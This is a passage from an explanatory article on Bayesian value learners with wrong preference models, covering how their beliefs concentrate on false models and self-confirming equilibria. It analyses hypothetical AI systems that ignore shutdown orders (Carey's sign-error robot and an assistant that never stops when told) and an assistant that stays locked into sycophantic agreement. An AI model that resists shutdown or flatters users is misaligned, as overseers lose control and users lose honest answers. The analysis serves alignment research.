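# Whether a Bayesian value learner with a wrong preference model settles on false values and stops correcting

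## What a value learner is and what it means for it to stop correcting

A value learner is an agent that infers what a person wants from that person's choices, ratings and orders, and acts on what it infers. The person it serves is called its principal. Researchers study value learning because people are bad at turning what they want into instructions. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes the textbook case of a vacuum robot that is rewarded for cleaning up dirt, and so earns the most reward by repeatedly dumping the same dirt and cleaning it up. A machine that starts out not knowing the goal and learns about it from its principal might avoid this.

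Many value learners are Bayesian, meaning they assign probabilities to hypotheses about the principal's values and revise those probabilities as evidence comes in. But a designer has to supply the hypotheses, and all of them may be false. Researchers disagree about what happens then, partly because they mean different things by "stops correcting".

### How the learner learns

A household assistant, for example, makes evening drinks for one person, its principal, and orders the supplies. It watches what the principal makes in the kitchen, sometimes asks "tea or coffee?", and is occasionally told "stop". All of this is evidence of what the principal values. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) showed that a demonstration, a comparison between two options, a push against a robot's arm and a press of its off switch can all be treated as choices a person makes based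 on what they value. The assistant can therefore use the same mathematics to learn from every kind of evidence it gets.

That mathematics works on preference models. A preference model is a hypothesis about what the principal values and how those values show in behaviour. Suppose the assistant has two. In the tea model the principal values tea at 1 and coffee at 0, and in the coffee model the numbers are the other way round. Before any evidence the assistant gives each a probability of one half, and this starting assignment is the prior. The likelihood is the probability that a model gives to what the principal then does. Bayes' rule multiplies prior by likelihood and rescales the results so that they add up to 1, which yields the updated probabilities, or posterior:

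posterior(model) = prior(model) × likelihood(evidence, given model) ÷ (the sum of prior × likelihood over all models)

The assistant still needs a rule that leads from values to choices. If it assumed that the principal always picks the better drink, a single absent-minded coffee would rule out the tea model for good. So the usual rule takes the principal to be noisily rational, meaning that they usually pick the better option but sometimes err at random. In the form that Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, use, the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(value/β):

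P(a) = exp(value(a)/β) ÷ (the sum of exp(value(b)/β) over all options b)

The number β measures the noise in the principal's choices. When β is near zero, the principal almost never errs, and when it is very large, they choose at random. With β = 1, the tea model gives tea a probability of about 0.73, and the coffee model gives it 0.27. One cup of tea raises the probability of the tea model from 0.50 to 0.73, a second raises it to 0.88, and a third to 0.95. A coffee on the fourth evening lowers it to 0.88. A Bayesian learner corrects itself through such updates, and this works well if one of the two models is true.

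To act, the assistant averages each option's value over the posterior and takes the option with the highest average. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), proved that planning for the average reward minimises the expected loss. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues added that in their setting a robot can behave optimally using only the current situation and its posterior, without the rest of its history. This is convenient if the truth is among the candidates, but otherwise anything the posterior cannot represent has no effect on the robot's decisions.

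*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses this choice rule as the standard model, under the name Boltzmann rationality. The rule has a well-known weakness. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) object that methods of this family assume the person is close to optimal, although people are often still finding out what they like. They give the example of a film viewer who tries one genre after another before settling on thrillers.

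### Two ways to leave out the truth

The model class is the set of preference models to which the learner gives nonzero prior probability. Bayes' rule only moves probability between models in this set, since a model that starts at zero stays at zero whatever the learner observes. A model class is misspecified if it does not contain the true preference model.

A value learner can miss the truth because its list of possible values lacks the real ones. For example, the principal may care about sleeping well when every model the assistant has is about taste. Tracking uncertainty more carefully will not help here. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) points out that a robot that tracks its uncertainty works out which hypothesis is correct, but never whether any of them is.

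A preference model can also have a suitable list of possible values but be wrong about how values show in behaviour. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A learner that assumes people do what they want, apart from small random errors, will conclude that this person wants to smoke. It may predict the person's smoking very well, so accurate prediction doesn't prove that the inferred values are right.

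Evans and colleagues also simulated a small case in which a person walks through a neighbourhood three times, ending up twice at a donut shop and once at a vegetarian café. One preference model allows for temptation by discounting a reward at delay d by a factor of 1/(1 + kd), so a reward counts for more when it is close than it did from a distance. The same curve describes people who take $100 now over $110 tomorrow but would wait from day 30 to day 31 for the extra $10. A learner using this model assigns a probability of 0.59 to the person preferring the café. A learner whose model leaves out temptation infers from the same walks that the person prefers donuts, and has to treat one of the walks as noise.

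Some errors about the principal's behaviour are harmless. Milli and colleagues looked at a robot that has the wrong β. If the robot acts on the maximum-likelihood estimate, the values under which the principal's orders would have been most probable, the error does not change its actions, because a wrong β only scales the estimated values and leaves their order the same. The error can change the actions of a fully Bayesian robot, because β also sets how much weight that robot gives the evidence relative to the prior.

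### How wrong a model is

Statisticians measure a model's misfit by its Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average evidence per observation favoring the truth over the model. If outcome y has true probability p(y) and the model assigns it probability q(y), the divergence is the sum of p(y) × ln(p(y)/q(y)) over all outcomes. The unit is the nat, which measures evidence on a natural-logarithm scale.

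Suppose the principal wants tea on half of all evenings, and a model assigns tea a probability of 0.6. On a tea evening, the model's log-likelihood is higher than the true model's by ln(0.6/0.5), or 0.182 nats. On a coffee evening, it is lower by ln(0.5/0.4), or 0.223 nats. The true model therefore gains half the difference on average, which is only about 0.020 nats per evening. After a hundred evenings, it would typically be ahead by about two nats, or odds of roughly 8 to 1.

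In a misspecified class, the true model is not among those the learner considers. *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2026) gives the example of a fair coin and a learner that considers only the probabilities 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 for heads. The Kullback-Leibler divergences of these models from the fair coin are about 0.144, 0.087, 0.020 and 0.511 nats, so 0.6 fits best, and by a theorem Berk proved in 1966, the learner's probability concentrates on it.

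The measure scores predictions, so a model can be very close to the truth in nats and still be wrong about something that matters a great deal to the principal. It also scores them only on the data the learner sees, so an assistant that never offers coffee gets little evidence to distinguish models that differ only about coffee.

### Three meanings of "stops correcting"

Calling a learner stuck may mean that its beliefs have concentrated, with nearly all the probability on one model or a small set of models. The learner still updates on new evidence, but it takes a long run of surprises to change its beliefs much. Once the assistant has seen twenty more teas than coffees, its odds for the tea model are nearly 500 million to one.

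The complaint may instead be that the assistant's actions have settled. It keeps brewing tea every evening, regardless of how its probabilities change.

"Stops correcting" may instead concern authority, meaning that the learner no longer seeks or heeds correction. It has given up deference, the practice of letting the principal approve, change or stop an action before the learner takes it.

These do not always occur together. Esponda and Pouzo, following Berk, describe a learner that watches a fair coin but considers only two probabilities of heads, 0.25 and 0.75. The two models fit equally badly, so the balance of evidence between them drifts at random, and the posterior swings forever between near-certainty in one and near-certainty in the other. Suppose the assistant has two such models of how often the principal wants tea, and its only task is to keep the kettle full. Both drinks need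 hot water, so it fills the kettle every evening even though its beliefs never settle. It can also still obey an order to leave the kettle alone.

Beliefs can also concentrate while actions keep changing. Another of Esponda and Pouzo's examples is a seller who can charge 2 or 10 and whose models of demand are all wrong. The seller can't settle on either price, because sales at each one shift the seller's belief towards models in which the other looks more profitable. If the proportions of the two prices settle down, the belief converges on a single demand curve that makes both prices look equally profitable, and the price keeps alternating. The seller could still submit each price to an owner for approval.

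Whether a robot obeys does not depend only on how uncertain it is or whether its model is correct. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) considers a robot that does not know whether a number θ is 0 or 1. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to the principal, so either 2 or −50, and a safe action is worth 1. A programming error reverses the sign, so the robot computes the value of the risky action as 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. The risky action now looks better to the robot whatever θ is. However unsure the robot is of θ, no order from the principal, including an order to shut down, will change what it does. Carey then gives the same robot a hard-coded rule to shut down on command. Even with the sign error, it shuts down, provided it has no way to bypass the shutdown button.

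Carey's robot sticks to one course of action, but an assistant can also lack only deference. Suppose its posterior swings between two models that recommend different drinks, and both rank being switched off below serving any drink. The assistant will forever change its beliefs and the drinks it serves, but it will never stop when told to.

A learner that has found the truth should concentrate on it, so none of this is a fault in itself. Milli and colleagues found that a robot with correct models grows less obedient as it learns, until it follows only the orders that are in fact best, and that this leaves its principal better off. The worry is that a learner will stop correcting while its model is still wrong. In the worst case, called lock-in, the learner's beliefs and actions have settled on a wrong model, and the data it goes on to produce do not change them. A locked-in assistant might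 still put the teapot down when told, but brew tea again the next evening.

### Where the question came from

The question grew out of inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of inferring an agent's reward from its behaviour. Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, and two years later Andrew Ng and Russell published *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal. Ramachandran and Amir made the problem Bayesian in 2007, reasoning that behaviour usually fits many reward functions and a learner should spread its probability over them. In 2016 Hadfield-Menell and colleagues replaced the passive observer with a robot that acts alongside the human in an assistance game. Both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows at the start what it is. The same group's next paper, on whether a robot would let itself be switched off, left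 wrong models to future work, and in 2017 both Carey and Milli and colleagues studied them. Economists had meanwhile been studying people who learn with wrong models, and *Epistemic Traps* applied that work to AI systems in 2026.

Berk holds that beliefs settle on the wrong model that best fits the evidence, as long as only one model fits best. Esponda and Pouzo add that a learner's own actions can produce the data that keep a wrong model in place, as do Xu, Qu and colleagues in *Epistemic Traps* (2026). Both groups also describe learners that keep switching actions because each action produces evidence in favour of another. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues hold that a learner unsure of its principal's values has a reason to let the principal correct it. Carey denies this for learners whose models are wrong.

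## The view that beliefs settle on the best-fitting wrong model

The easiest learner to analyse is one that only watches. Suppose every day a shop asks the assistant's principal to approve a purchase, and the assistant sees the answer but influences neither the offers nor the answers. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that when none of such a learner's models is true, nearly all its probability still gathers on the models with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. Berk named this set of models the asymptotic carrier.

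### What the theorem assumes

Esponda and Pouzo give a modern version of the theorem with explicit conditions. The observations have to be independent draws from one fixed distribution, so the principal's approval rate cannot drift and today's answer cannot depend on yesterday's. The prior has to give some probability to every part of the model class. Each model has to be specified by a finite set of numbers, each within a closed and bounded range, and a slight change in those numbers may change the predictions only slightly. Finally, every model has to give some probability to anything the principal actually does.

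Most of these conditions are easy to meet when the learner considers only a few models. The hard ones for a value learner are independence and a fixed distribution, because what people bought yesterday can affect what they choose today, and people change their minds.

### Why the worse models lose

The proof starts from Bayes' rule. After t observations, the posterior probability of a model m is proportional to

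prior(m) × exp(−S(m)), where S(m) = the sum of ln(p(y)/m(y)) over the observations so far.

Here p(y) is the true probability of the answer the principal gave, and m(y) is the probability the model assigned to it. The assistant doesn't know p and doesn't need to, because the same p appears in every model's sum and cancels when the assistant rescales its probabilities to add up to 1.

By the law of large numbers, the average of many independent draws approaches its expected value. The expected value of ln(p(y)/m(y)) is the KL divergence of m from the truth, so after many observations S(m) is roughly t × KL(m).

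Dividing one model's posterior by that of the best-fitting model gives

posterior(m) ÷ posterior(best) ≈ (prior(m) ÷ prior(best)) × exp(−t × gap), where gap = KL(m) − KL(best).

Every model that fits worse than the best one has a positive gap, so its probability shrinks exponentially at a rate equal to that gap. The prior contributes only a constant factor, which the exponential decay eventually outweighs.

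When the class contains a continuous range of models, the law of large numbers has to hold for all of them at once, so the theorem requires bounded ranges and smoothly changing predictions. The prior also has to put some probability close to the best fit, because evidence can't raise a probability of zero. Esponda and Pouzo show that, under these conditions, any closed set of models that leaves out the best fit loses its probability exponentially. Models very near the best fit fit the data almost as well and lose probability very slowly, so the posterior narrows around the best fit gradually.

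The result also holds without a prior. Esponda and Pouzo note that maximum-likelihood estimation, which doesn't use one, ends up at the same best-fitting model, as White showed in 1982.

### A principal who approves half the time

Suppose the principal approves each purchase with probability 0.5, but the assistant considers only the probabilities 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. These numbers come from Esponda and Pouzo's coin example, but here each probability also implies a value. Under the noisily rational choice rule with β = 1, someone who approves with probability 0.6 values buying above not buying by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, and someone who approves half the time is indifferent. The table gives the implied values, the gaps, and the odds that an assistant with equal priors would reach after exactly 50 approvals in 100 days.

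| Approval probability in the model | Implied value of buying | Gap to the 0.6 model, in nats | Odds for 0.6 over this model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −1.10 | 0.123 | about 230,000 to 1 |
| 0.3 | −0.85 | 0.067 | about 800 to 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0 | (best fit) |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.490 | about 2 × 10²¹ to 1 |

The assistant is now 99.9% sure that the principal mildly wants these purchases, but the principal doesn't care either way. A very different prior would only have delayed this conclusion. If the assistant had started out thinking 0.3 was a thousand times more likely than 0.6, about a hundred more days of evidence would have offset that prior.

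The figure of 800 to 1 assumes an even split of answers, but real records vary. Each approval doubles the odds for 0.6 over 0.3, and each refusal multiplies them by 4/7. With 45 approvals in 100 days, the odds are only about 1.5 to 1, and with 55 they are about 400,000 to 1. The worse model, 0.3, has roughly a 14% chance of being ahead after 100 days and about a one in 3,000 chance after 1,000 days.

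### How fast confidence grows

The odds favoring a false best fit grow exponentially, as they do for a true model, but the rates can differ. If the principal really approved with probability 0.6, the gap between 0.6 and 0.3 would be 0.192 nats instead of 0.067, and the typical odds after 100 days would be about 220 million to 1. The gap between 0.6 and 0.9, however, is larger when the truth is 0.5 (0.490 nats) than it would be if the truth were 0.6 (0.311 nats), so the assistant becomes confident in 0.6 over 0.9 faster because its best model is wrong.

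Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) write in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* that, in general, a learner with a false class concentrates as fast as it would with a correct model only if the class is convex. A class is convex if it contains every mixture of its members. The assistant's list of four is not convex. A mixture that gives weight 1/3 to the 0.3 model and 2/3 to the 0.6 model would predict approval with the true probability, 0.5, but this mixture isn't on the list. Grünwald and van Ommen point out that adding all the mixtures would be impractical for many realistic classes.

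In one common setting, a learner's stated confidence grows exactly as fast as it would if its model were right. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, consider a learner that estimates an average and assumes that the observations scatter around it with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose the assistant uses this method to estimate how hot the principal likes the tea from the temperatures the principal asks for, which actually have a standard deviation of 3 degrees. The estimate still approaches the right temperature. After 100 requests, the assistant gives a 95% range of about 0.2 degrees either side of its estimate, as it would if its assumption were true. The range should be about 0.6 degrees either side, and the assistant's range contains the right temperature only about half the time. If the requests scattered less than the assistant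 assumes, its range would be too wide.

### Why the learner expects its beliefs to converge

One argument seems to guarantee that a Bayesian learner's beliefs will settle. If the learner expected tomorrow's evidence to raise its probability for some hypothesis, it should have raised that probability already. So its current probability equals the probability it expects, on average, to hold tomorrow. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale, and Joseph Doob proved that a martingale that stays between fixed bounds converges with probability 1. Probabilities stay between 0 and 1, so the theorem applies to them.

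The argument's weakness is that it averages over the assistant's own forecast, which may be wrong. For example, an assistant might allow only approval probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75, and currently give 0.75 a probability of 0.9. It then expects approval tomorrow with probability 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25, or 0.70. An approval would raise its belief in 0.75 to 0.964, and a refusal would lower it to 0.75. Weighted by the assistant's forecast, these average to 0.9, as the argument requires. But if the principal actually approves with probability 0.5, they average to 0.857, so the belief falls on average and is no longer a martingale.

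Esponda and Pouzo (2016) point out in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* that beliefs are certain to converge under the learner's own prior, but this does not guarantee convergence under the true distribution if the prior excludes it. Berk's theorem avoids this problem because its proof takes averages under the true distribution.

In *Bayesian Orgulity*, Belot (2013) argues that the learner's assurance is worth little even when it has left out no possibility. Belot's example is a Bayesian who sees the digits of an endless binary sequence and must judge whether the sequence eventually repeats, as the expansion of a rational number does. Suppose no finite run of digits can settle the question for this learner permanently. Someone could then show it a repeating pattern until it thinks repetition more likely than not, break the pattern until it thinks the opposite, and so on forever. In a precise topological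 sense, most sequences will keep such a learner changing its mind, yet it must assign probability zero to ever seeing one of them. Belot concludes that Bayesianism makes "a certain sort of arrogance rationally mandatory".

This is an objection to Bayesianism as an account of rationality, and it may not matter much to an engineer. The narrower practical lesson for a value learner is that the assistant's certainty that it will converge on the right preferences follows from its prior, and it would be just as certain if its prior excluded those preferences.

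### When two models fit equally well

The theorem promises convergence to a single model only if one model fits best. As with the fair coin, an assistant that allows just 0.25 and 0.75 swings between them for ever if the principal approves half the time. Each approval multiplies its odds for 0.75 by 3, and each refusal divides them by 3, so with equal priors

odds for 0.75 over 0.25 = 3^(approvals − refusals).

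The difference between approvals and refusals is a random walk, which returns to zero infinitely often and passes every level in both directions.

However, the assistant would rarely look undecided. The chance that the odds are 9 to 1 or closer to even is about 24% after 100 days and about 2% after 10,000 days. Otherwise, the assistant strongly favours one model. The average wait for the walk to return to zero is infinite, so someone who watched for only a few months could easily think the assistant's belief had settled.

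Autzen (2017), in *Bayesian Convergence and the Fair-Balance Paradox*, considers an agent that compares two broad hypotheses about a fair coin, that it favours heads and that it favours tails. If both hypotheses exclude chances of heads close to one half, then after enough tosses the agent is nearly certain of one hypothesis, and it is equally likely to be either. If the hypotheses include chances arbitrarily close to one half, the probability the agent gives the first is equally likely to end up anywhere between 0 and 1. Autzen thinks that a good method should instead move towards giving each hypothesis a probability of one half, because both are false and equally far from the truth.

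Exact ties may be rare, and Autzen agrees that when one false model is closer to the truth, it eventually wins, but this can take a long time. Suppose the principal approves with probability 0.51, which makes 0.75 the better of the two models. After 100 days, there is still about a 38% chance that the worse model is ahead. By then the odds typically favour the leading model by thousands to one, so the assistant may well be nearly certain of the wrong one. It takes about 10,000 days for the chance that the worse model is ahead to fall to 2%. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident? (2020)* describes a similar problem in statistical practice, where posteriors often concentrate entirely on one model and so give the impression of overwhelming support for it.

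### Prediction and action

The best-fitting model does not always lead to the best action. Suppose the assistant must decide whether to clear a shelf for the day's purchase, which is worth doing only if the probability that the principal will approve is above 0.55. Using the best-fitting model, which puts that probability at 0.6, the assistant would clear the shelf, which is a mistake. The 0.3 model fits worse but would have led to the right decision.

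Grünwald and van Ommen show that in linear regression with noise of constant size, the model with the smallest KL divergence also has the smallest average squared error. The best fit would therefore serve a learner well if it only needs to keep its squared errors small. But in *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*, Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2024) conclude that best-fitting values matter for decisions only in special cases. They studied when a Bayesian decision-maker's beliefs would concentrate on the best-fitting value and found that small changes to the prior can prevent this.

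One guarantee about prediction holds when the theorem's conditions fail. In *Embedded World-Models*, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute treat each hypothesis as an expert that the learner weights by its posterior probability. The learner gives any sequence of events a probability of at least its prior for an expert times the probability that expert gives the sequence. The learner's total log-loss, the sum of −ln(probability assigned to what happened), can therefore exceed that expert's by at most ln(1/prior). For an assistant with four equally likely models, this limit is about 1.39 nats over its lifetime, whatever the principal does. Demski and Garrabrant warn that the guarantee covers only prediction and that estimates of hidden variables, which here include the principal's values, may still be bad.

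### Preferences that change and data that depend on each other

The proof requires the average log-likelihood ratio to converge, and independence is one way to ensure that. Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating*, extended the result to many kinds of dependent data by using a more general law of averages, though some sequences satisfy no such law.

The essay *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* compares two cases in which a learner assumes that coin tosses are independent and initially considers every possible bias equally likely. After h heads in n tosses, it predicts heads with probability (h + 1)/(n + 2). If heads and tails strictly alternate, the prediction approaches 1/2, which is the best approximation the learner has but misses a perfectly regular pattern. An assistant that learned this way would never notice that its principal drinks tea and coffee on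 alternate evenings.

In the other sequence, one head is followed by two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. After the four heads, the learner predicts another head with probability 2/3, but eight tails follow. It then predicts heads with probability 0.35, and sixteen heads follow. The prediction keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3, and it favors the wrong outcome every time a new run begins. A principal whose phases of liking and disliking something kept getting longer in this way would have the same effect on the assistant.

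Even if the principal's preferences change only once, the assistant can take a long time to adjust. Suppose the principal approves half of all purchases for 1,000 days and only 30% after that, so that the 0.3 model becomes exactly right. By day 1,000, the assistant's log-odds for 0.6 over 0.3 are typically about 67 nats, and the new evidence reduces them by only 0.184 nats a day on average. The two models therefore take about 360 days to become equally probable. If the change came after 10,000 days, this would take about ten years. The assistant is still updating correctly by its own assumptions, under which a principal's approval rate never changes and old answers count as much as new ones.

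*Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extends Berk's result to very large model classes and shows that these classes need further conditions even when the data are independent. Once the assistant starts choosing the purchases itself, its choices determine which of the principal's answers it sees, so the best-fitting model can change with the assistant's behaviour.

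## The view that the learner's own actions keep the wrong model in place

Xu and colleagues study sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with users who are wrong, using a model in which an assistant's principal often makes mistaken claims. The assistant can agree with each claim or honestly correct it, the principal approves or disapproves of the reply, and the assistant tries to maximize approval. The assistant represents the principal's tastes with a single number, θ. It assumes that the principal approves of agreement with probability θ and of honest correction with probability 1 − θ, so it treats any evidence that the principal likes agreement as evidence that they dislike honest correction.

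Suppose the principal approves of agreement 60% of the time and of honest correction 80% of the time. The model class is misspecified because no value of θ fits both figures: agreement requires θ = 0.6 and honesty requires θ = 0.2. Honesty is the better choice, but an assistant that always agrees will see 60% approval, conclude that θ is 0.6, and expect honesty to earn only 40%. It therefore keeps agreeing and never observes that honesty earns 80%.

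### Berk–Nash equilibrium

Esponda and Pouzo introduced Berk–Nash equilibrium to describe behaviour that supports itself in this way. The definition needs a measure of fit that depends on what the learner does. For an action a and a model θ, let K(θ, a) be the KL divergence of the model's predictions from the true outcomes when the learner takes a. If the learner takes each action a in a share σ(a) of rounds, the model's overall misfit is the weighted average

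K(θ, σ) = the sum of σ(a) × K(θ, a) over all actions a.

The best-fitting models for σ are the ones that make this average smallest. The shares σ form a Berk–Nash equilibrium if the learner can hold a belief that meets two conditions:

1. The belief gives probability only to the best-fitting models for σ.
2. Every action the learner takes under σ has the highest expected value under that belief.

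In this equilibrium, the learner's belief only has to be the best available in its model class, whereas a Nash equilibrium would require it to be correct. An action the learner never takes has no weight in the average, so its true outcomes don't affect which models fit best. Esponda and Pouzo proved that such an equilibrium always exists when there are finitely many actions and outcomes, although the learner may have to mix several actions.

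In the approval model, Xu and colleagues show, there is always exactly one best-fitting θ. If the assistant agrees in a share s of rounds, it is

θ = 0.6 × s + 0.2 × (1 − s).

Always agreeing and always being honest are both equilibria. An assistant that always agrees has s = 1 and θ = 0.6, so it expects 60% approval for agreeing and 40% for honesty, and it keeps agreeing. An assistant that is always honest has s = 0 and θ = 0.2, so it expects 80% approval for honesty and 20% for agreeing, and it stays honest. There is a third equilibrium at s = 0.75, where θ is exactly 0.5 and the assistant is indifferent. This one is unstable, because a little more agreeing pushes θ above 0.5 and gives the assistant a reason to agree more.

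If the learner knew both approval rates, Xu and colleagues point out, it would be honest whenever honesty earned more approval. With the single number θ, honesty is the only equilibrium if the principal approves of it more than half the time and of agreement less than half the time. Raising the approval rate for honesty from 80% to 95% would therefore leave agreeing in place as an equilibrium, because an assistant that always agrees never sees the improvement. (If both rates are below one half, each action undermines itself and the assistant keeps switching.)

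### Why settled behaviour has to be an equilibrium

Esponda and Pouzo also proved that if a learner's actions settle down, they settle on a Berk–Nash equilibrium. The argument is short when there are finitely many actions. If the learner always takes action a from some round on, the outcomes it sees from then on come from one fixed distribution, so Berk's theorem ought to apply.

However, the learner may have stayed with a only because the outcomes happened to be favourable, in which case they are not a fair sample. *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning* (Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack, 2021) deals with this through a construction in which an endless list of outcomes is drawn at random for each action before the start, and the learner reads the next entry on an action's list each time it takes that action. With probability 1, the frequencies on the whole list match the true probabilities,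 whatever reason the learner had for reading on. The learner's probability therefore concentrates on the models that best fit a, which is the first condition.

The second condition follows from continuity. The learner's beliefs may keep moving among several best-fitting models, but along some sequence of rounds they approach a limiting belief. In each of those rounds, action a had the highest expected value. Expected values change only slightly when beliefs change slightly, so no other action can be strictly better under the limiting belief. Action a is therefore best under a belief that gives probability only to the models that fit best when the learner takes a.

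This argument covers a short-sighted learner, which always takes the action that looks best for the current round. A far-sighted learner might choose an action that looks worse for now because it expects to learn from it. Fudenberg and colleagues proved that the actions it settles on are still equilibria, however much weight it gives the future. Once the learner expects to learn nothing more from its usual action, only the alternatives might offer useful information. If it still prefers the usual action, that action must look better for the current round.

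The reasoning assumes that the same decision recurs every round, which is not true for an assistant whose choices use up supplies or change the principal's habits. Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes*, extended the equilibrium to such cases and found that information can then have negative value to the learner. Steady behaviour is still an equilibrium if the learner is impatient enough. For a patient learner, they showed this only for steady states in which the learner thinks it has nothing left to learn.

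A stronger version of the theorem also covers cases where several models fit equally well. Fudenberg and colleagues give the example of a seller who can charge 3, 4, 5, 6 or 7. Customers' valuations are spread evenly between 3 and 7, but the seller thinks the range is either 0 to 8 or 2 to 10. At a price of 5, half the customers buy, while the two models predict three eighths and five eighths, so they fit equally well. A price of 5 is best if valuations run from 2 to 10, which makes it a Berk–Nash equilibrium. But sooner or later a run of poor sales convinces the seller that valuations run from 0 to 8, and the seller switches to 4, the best price under that model. Under the stronger version, an action can be permanent only if, for every best-fitting model, it is best under some belief confined to models that predict the same outcomes for that action as that model does.

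### When an equilibrium is stable

Even if settled behaviour is always an equilibrium, a given equilibrium might not survive a run of bad luck. Fudenberg and colleagues call an action uniformly stable if the probability that a learner ends up taking it for ever can be made as near to 1 as we like by starting the learner's beliefs close enough to the action's best-fitting models. Beliefs are close if they put nearly all their probability on models whose predictions for that action nearly match those of the best-fitting ones. They proved that an action is uniformly stable exactly when it is a uniformly strict equilibrium, meaning that it is the unique best choice under every belief over its best-fitting models.

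Both actions in the approval model qualify. Each has a single best-fitting θ, under which it beats the other action, by 0.6 to 0.4 for agreeing and 0.8 to 0.2 for honesty.

A proof of stability must bound the chance that a worse-fitting model ever catches up. The odds are awkward to use for this because their expected value can grow while the odds themselves shrink. For the principal who approves half of all purchases, each approval halves the odds for the 0.3 model over the better-fitting 0.6 model, and each refusal multiplies them by 7/4. These factors average 1.125, so the expected odds for the worse model rise by 12.5% a day. The odds still almost certainly shrink to zero in the end, but rare long runs of refusals dominate the average.

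Fudenberg and colleagues, building on an observation by Frick, Iijima and Ishii, look at a small power of the odds instead. The fourth root works here, since an approval multiplies it by 0.841 and a refusal by 1.150, which average to slightly less than 1. If the expected value of a positive quantity never rises, the chance that it ever reaches k times its starting level is at most 1/k. If the odds for 0.3 start at 1 to 10,000, their fourth root starts at 0.1 and must grow tenfold for the odds to reach 1 to 1. The chance that this ever happens is at most 10%. If the odds start at 1 to 100 million, it is at most 1%.

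The same approach works for far-sighted learners. When beliefs are concentrated enough on the best-fitting models, the learner sees little left to find out, so experimenting is worth less to it than the advantage of its usual action. Conversely, if some best-fitting model makes another action at least as good, a learner that starts out certain of that model can take the other action forever, so the usual action isn't uniformly stable.

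In the approval model, planning further ahead gives the assistant no more reason to try honesty. Suppose it counts both approval of agreement and disapproval of honesty as evidence for agreeing. By its own assumptions, each reply favors agreeing with probability θ, whichever action it took. It therefore expects to learn exactly as much from another round of agreeing as from an honest correction.

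### Reaching an equilibrium from any starting belief

Stability applies to a learner that already nearly believes the wrong model, but a designer would also want to know whether a learner with different initial beliefs can come to believe it. Fudenberg and colleagues call an action positively attractive if the learner has some chance of settling on it from every prior that gives some weight to every part of the model class.

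They proved that every uniformly strict equilibrium is positively attractive if the learner believes its actions don't affect the probabilities of the outcomes. In that case, some finite run of outcomes will bring the learner's beliefs close to the models that best fit the equilibrium action. That run has a positive probability, however small, and the stability theorem applies after it.

With replies scored as above, the approval model meets this condition as long as θ cannot be exactly 0 or 1, since those values would assign zero probability to outcomes that can occur. The assistant can therefore end up either always agreeing or always honest from any prior that excludes those values. A strong initial leaning towards honesty makes constant agreement less likely but does not rule it out.

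Without the condition, the learner may never reach a stable equilibrium even when one exists. In another example from Fudenberg and colleagues, a central bank chooses between a floating currency and one pegged to the dollar. Pegging is better and is a uniformly strict equilibrium. The bank thinks the probability that speculators would attack a pegged currency is either 10%, which is correct, or 90%. If it starts out confident enough in 90%, it floats the currency. Floating yields no evidence about attacks on a pegged currency, so the bank keeps floating forever.

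They also found that a patient enough learner that thinks the outcomes of one action carry no information about any other can reach any strict equilibrium in which the best-fitting models agree about the action it takes. They found that a learner can also get stuck at either end of the scale when actions, outcomes and models can all be ranked from low to high so that better outcomes make higher actions more attractive.

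In their example, a person chooses an effort of 0, 1 or 2, and the true probabilities of success are 1/12, 1/2 and 9/10, respectively. The payoff is the effort if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails, minus half the effort either way, so an effort of 2 is best. The person believes the probabilities are 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3, plus a shift for personal skill that is the same at every effort level. After making no effort for a while, the person sees success one time in twelve and infers the lowest possible skill, a shift of −1/4. The person then expects an effort of 2 to succeed only five times in twelve, which isn't enough to make it worthwhile, and so continues to make no effort. This can happen from any prior that covers the whole range of skills.

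### How often the assistant ends up agreeing

In the approval model, the assistant's chance of ending up in the worse equilibrium can be calculated exactly. Suppose the assistant is short-sighted, starts with a uniform prior over θ, and tosses a fair coin when indifferent. Let D be the number of replies that have counted for agreeing minus the number that have counted for honesty. The assistant's estimate of θ is then above one half exactly when D is positive, so it agrees when D is positive, is honest when D is negative, and tosses the coin when D is zero.

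While D is positive, the assistant agrees, and D rises by 1 with probability 0.6 and falls by 1 with probability 0.4. Whether D ever gets back to zero is the classic problem of gambler's ruin. Let r be the probability that D, starting at 1, ever reaches 0. Either it falls at once, or it rises to 2 and then has to come down one level twice, so

r = 0.4 + 0.6 × r².

The solutions are 1 and 2/3, and 2/3 is the right one for a walk that drifts upward. So each time D reaches 1, the assistant has a 1/3 probability of agreeing forever.

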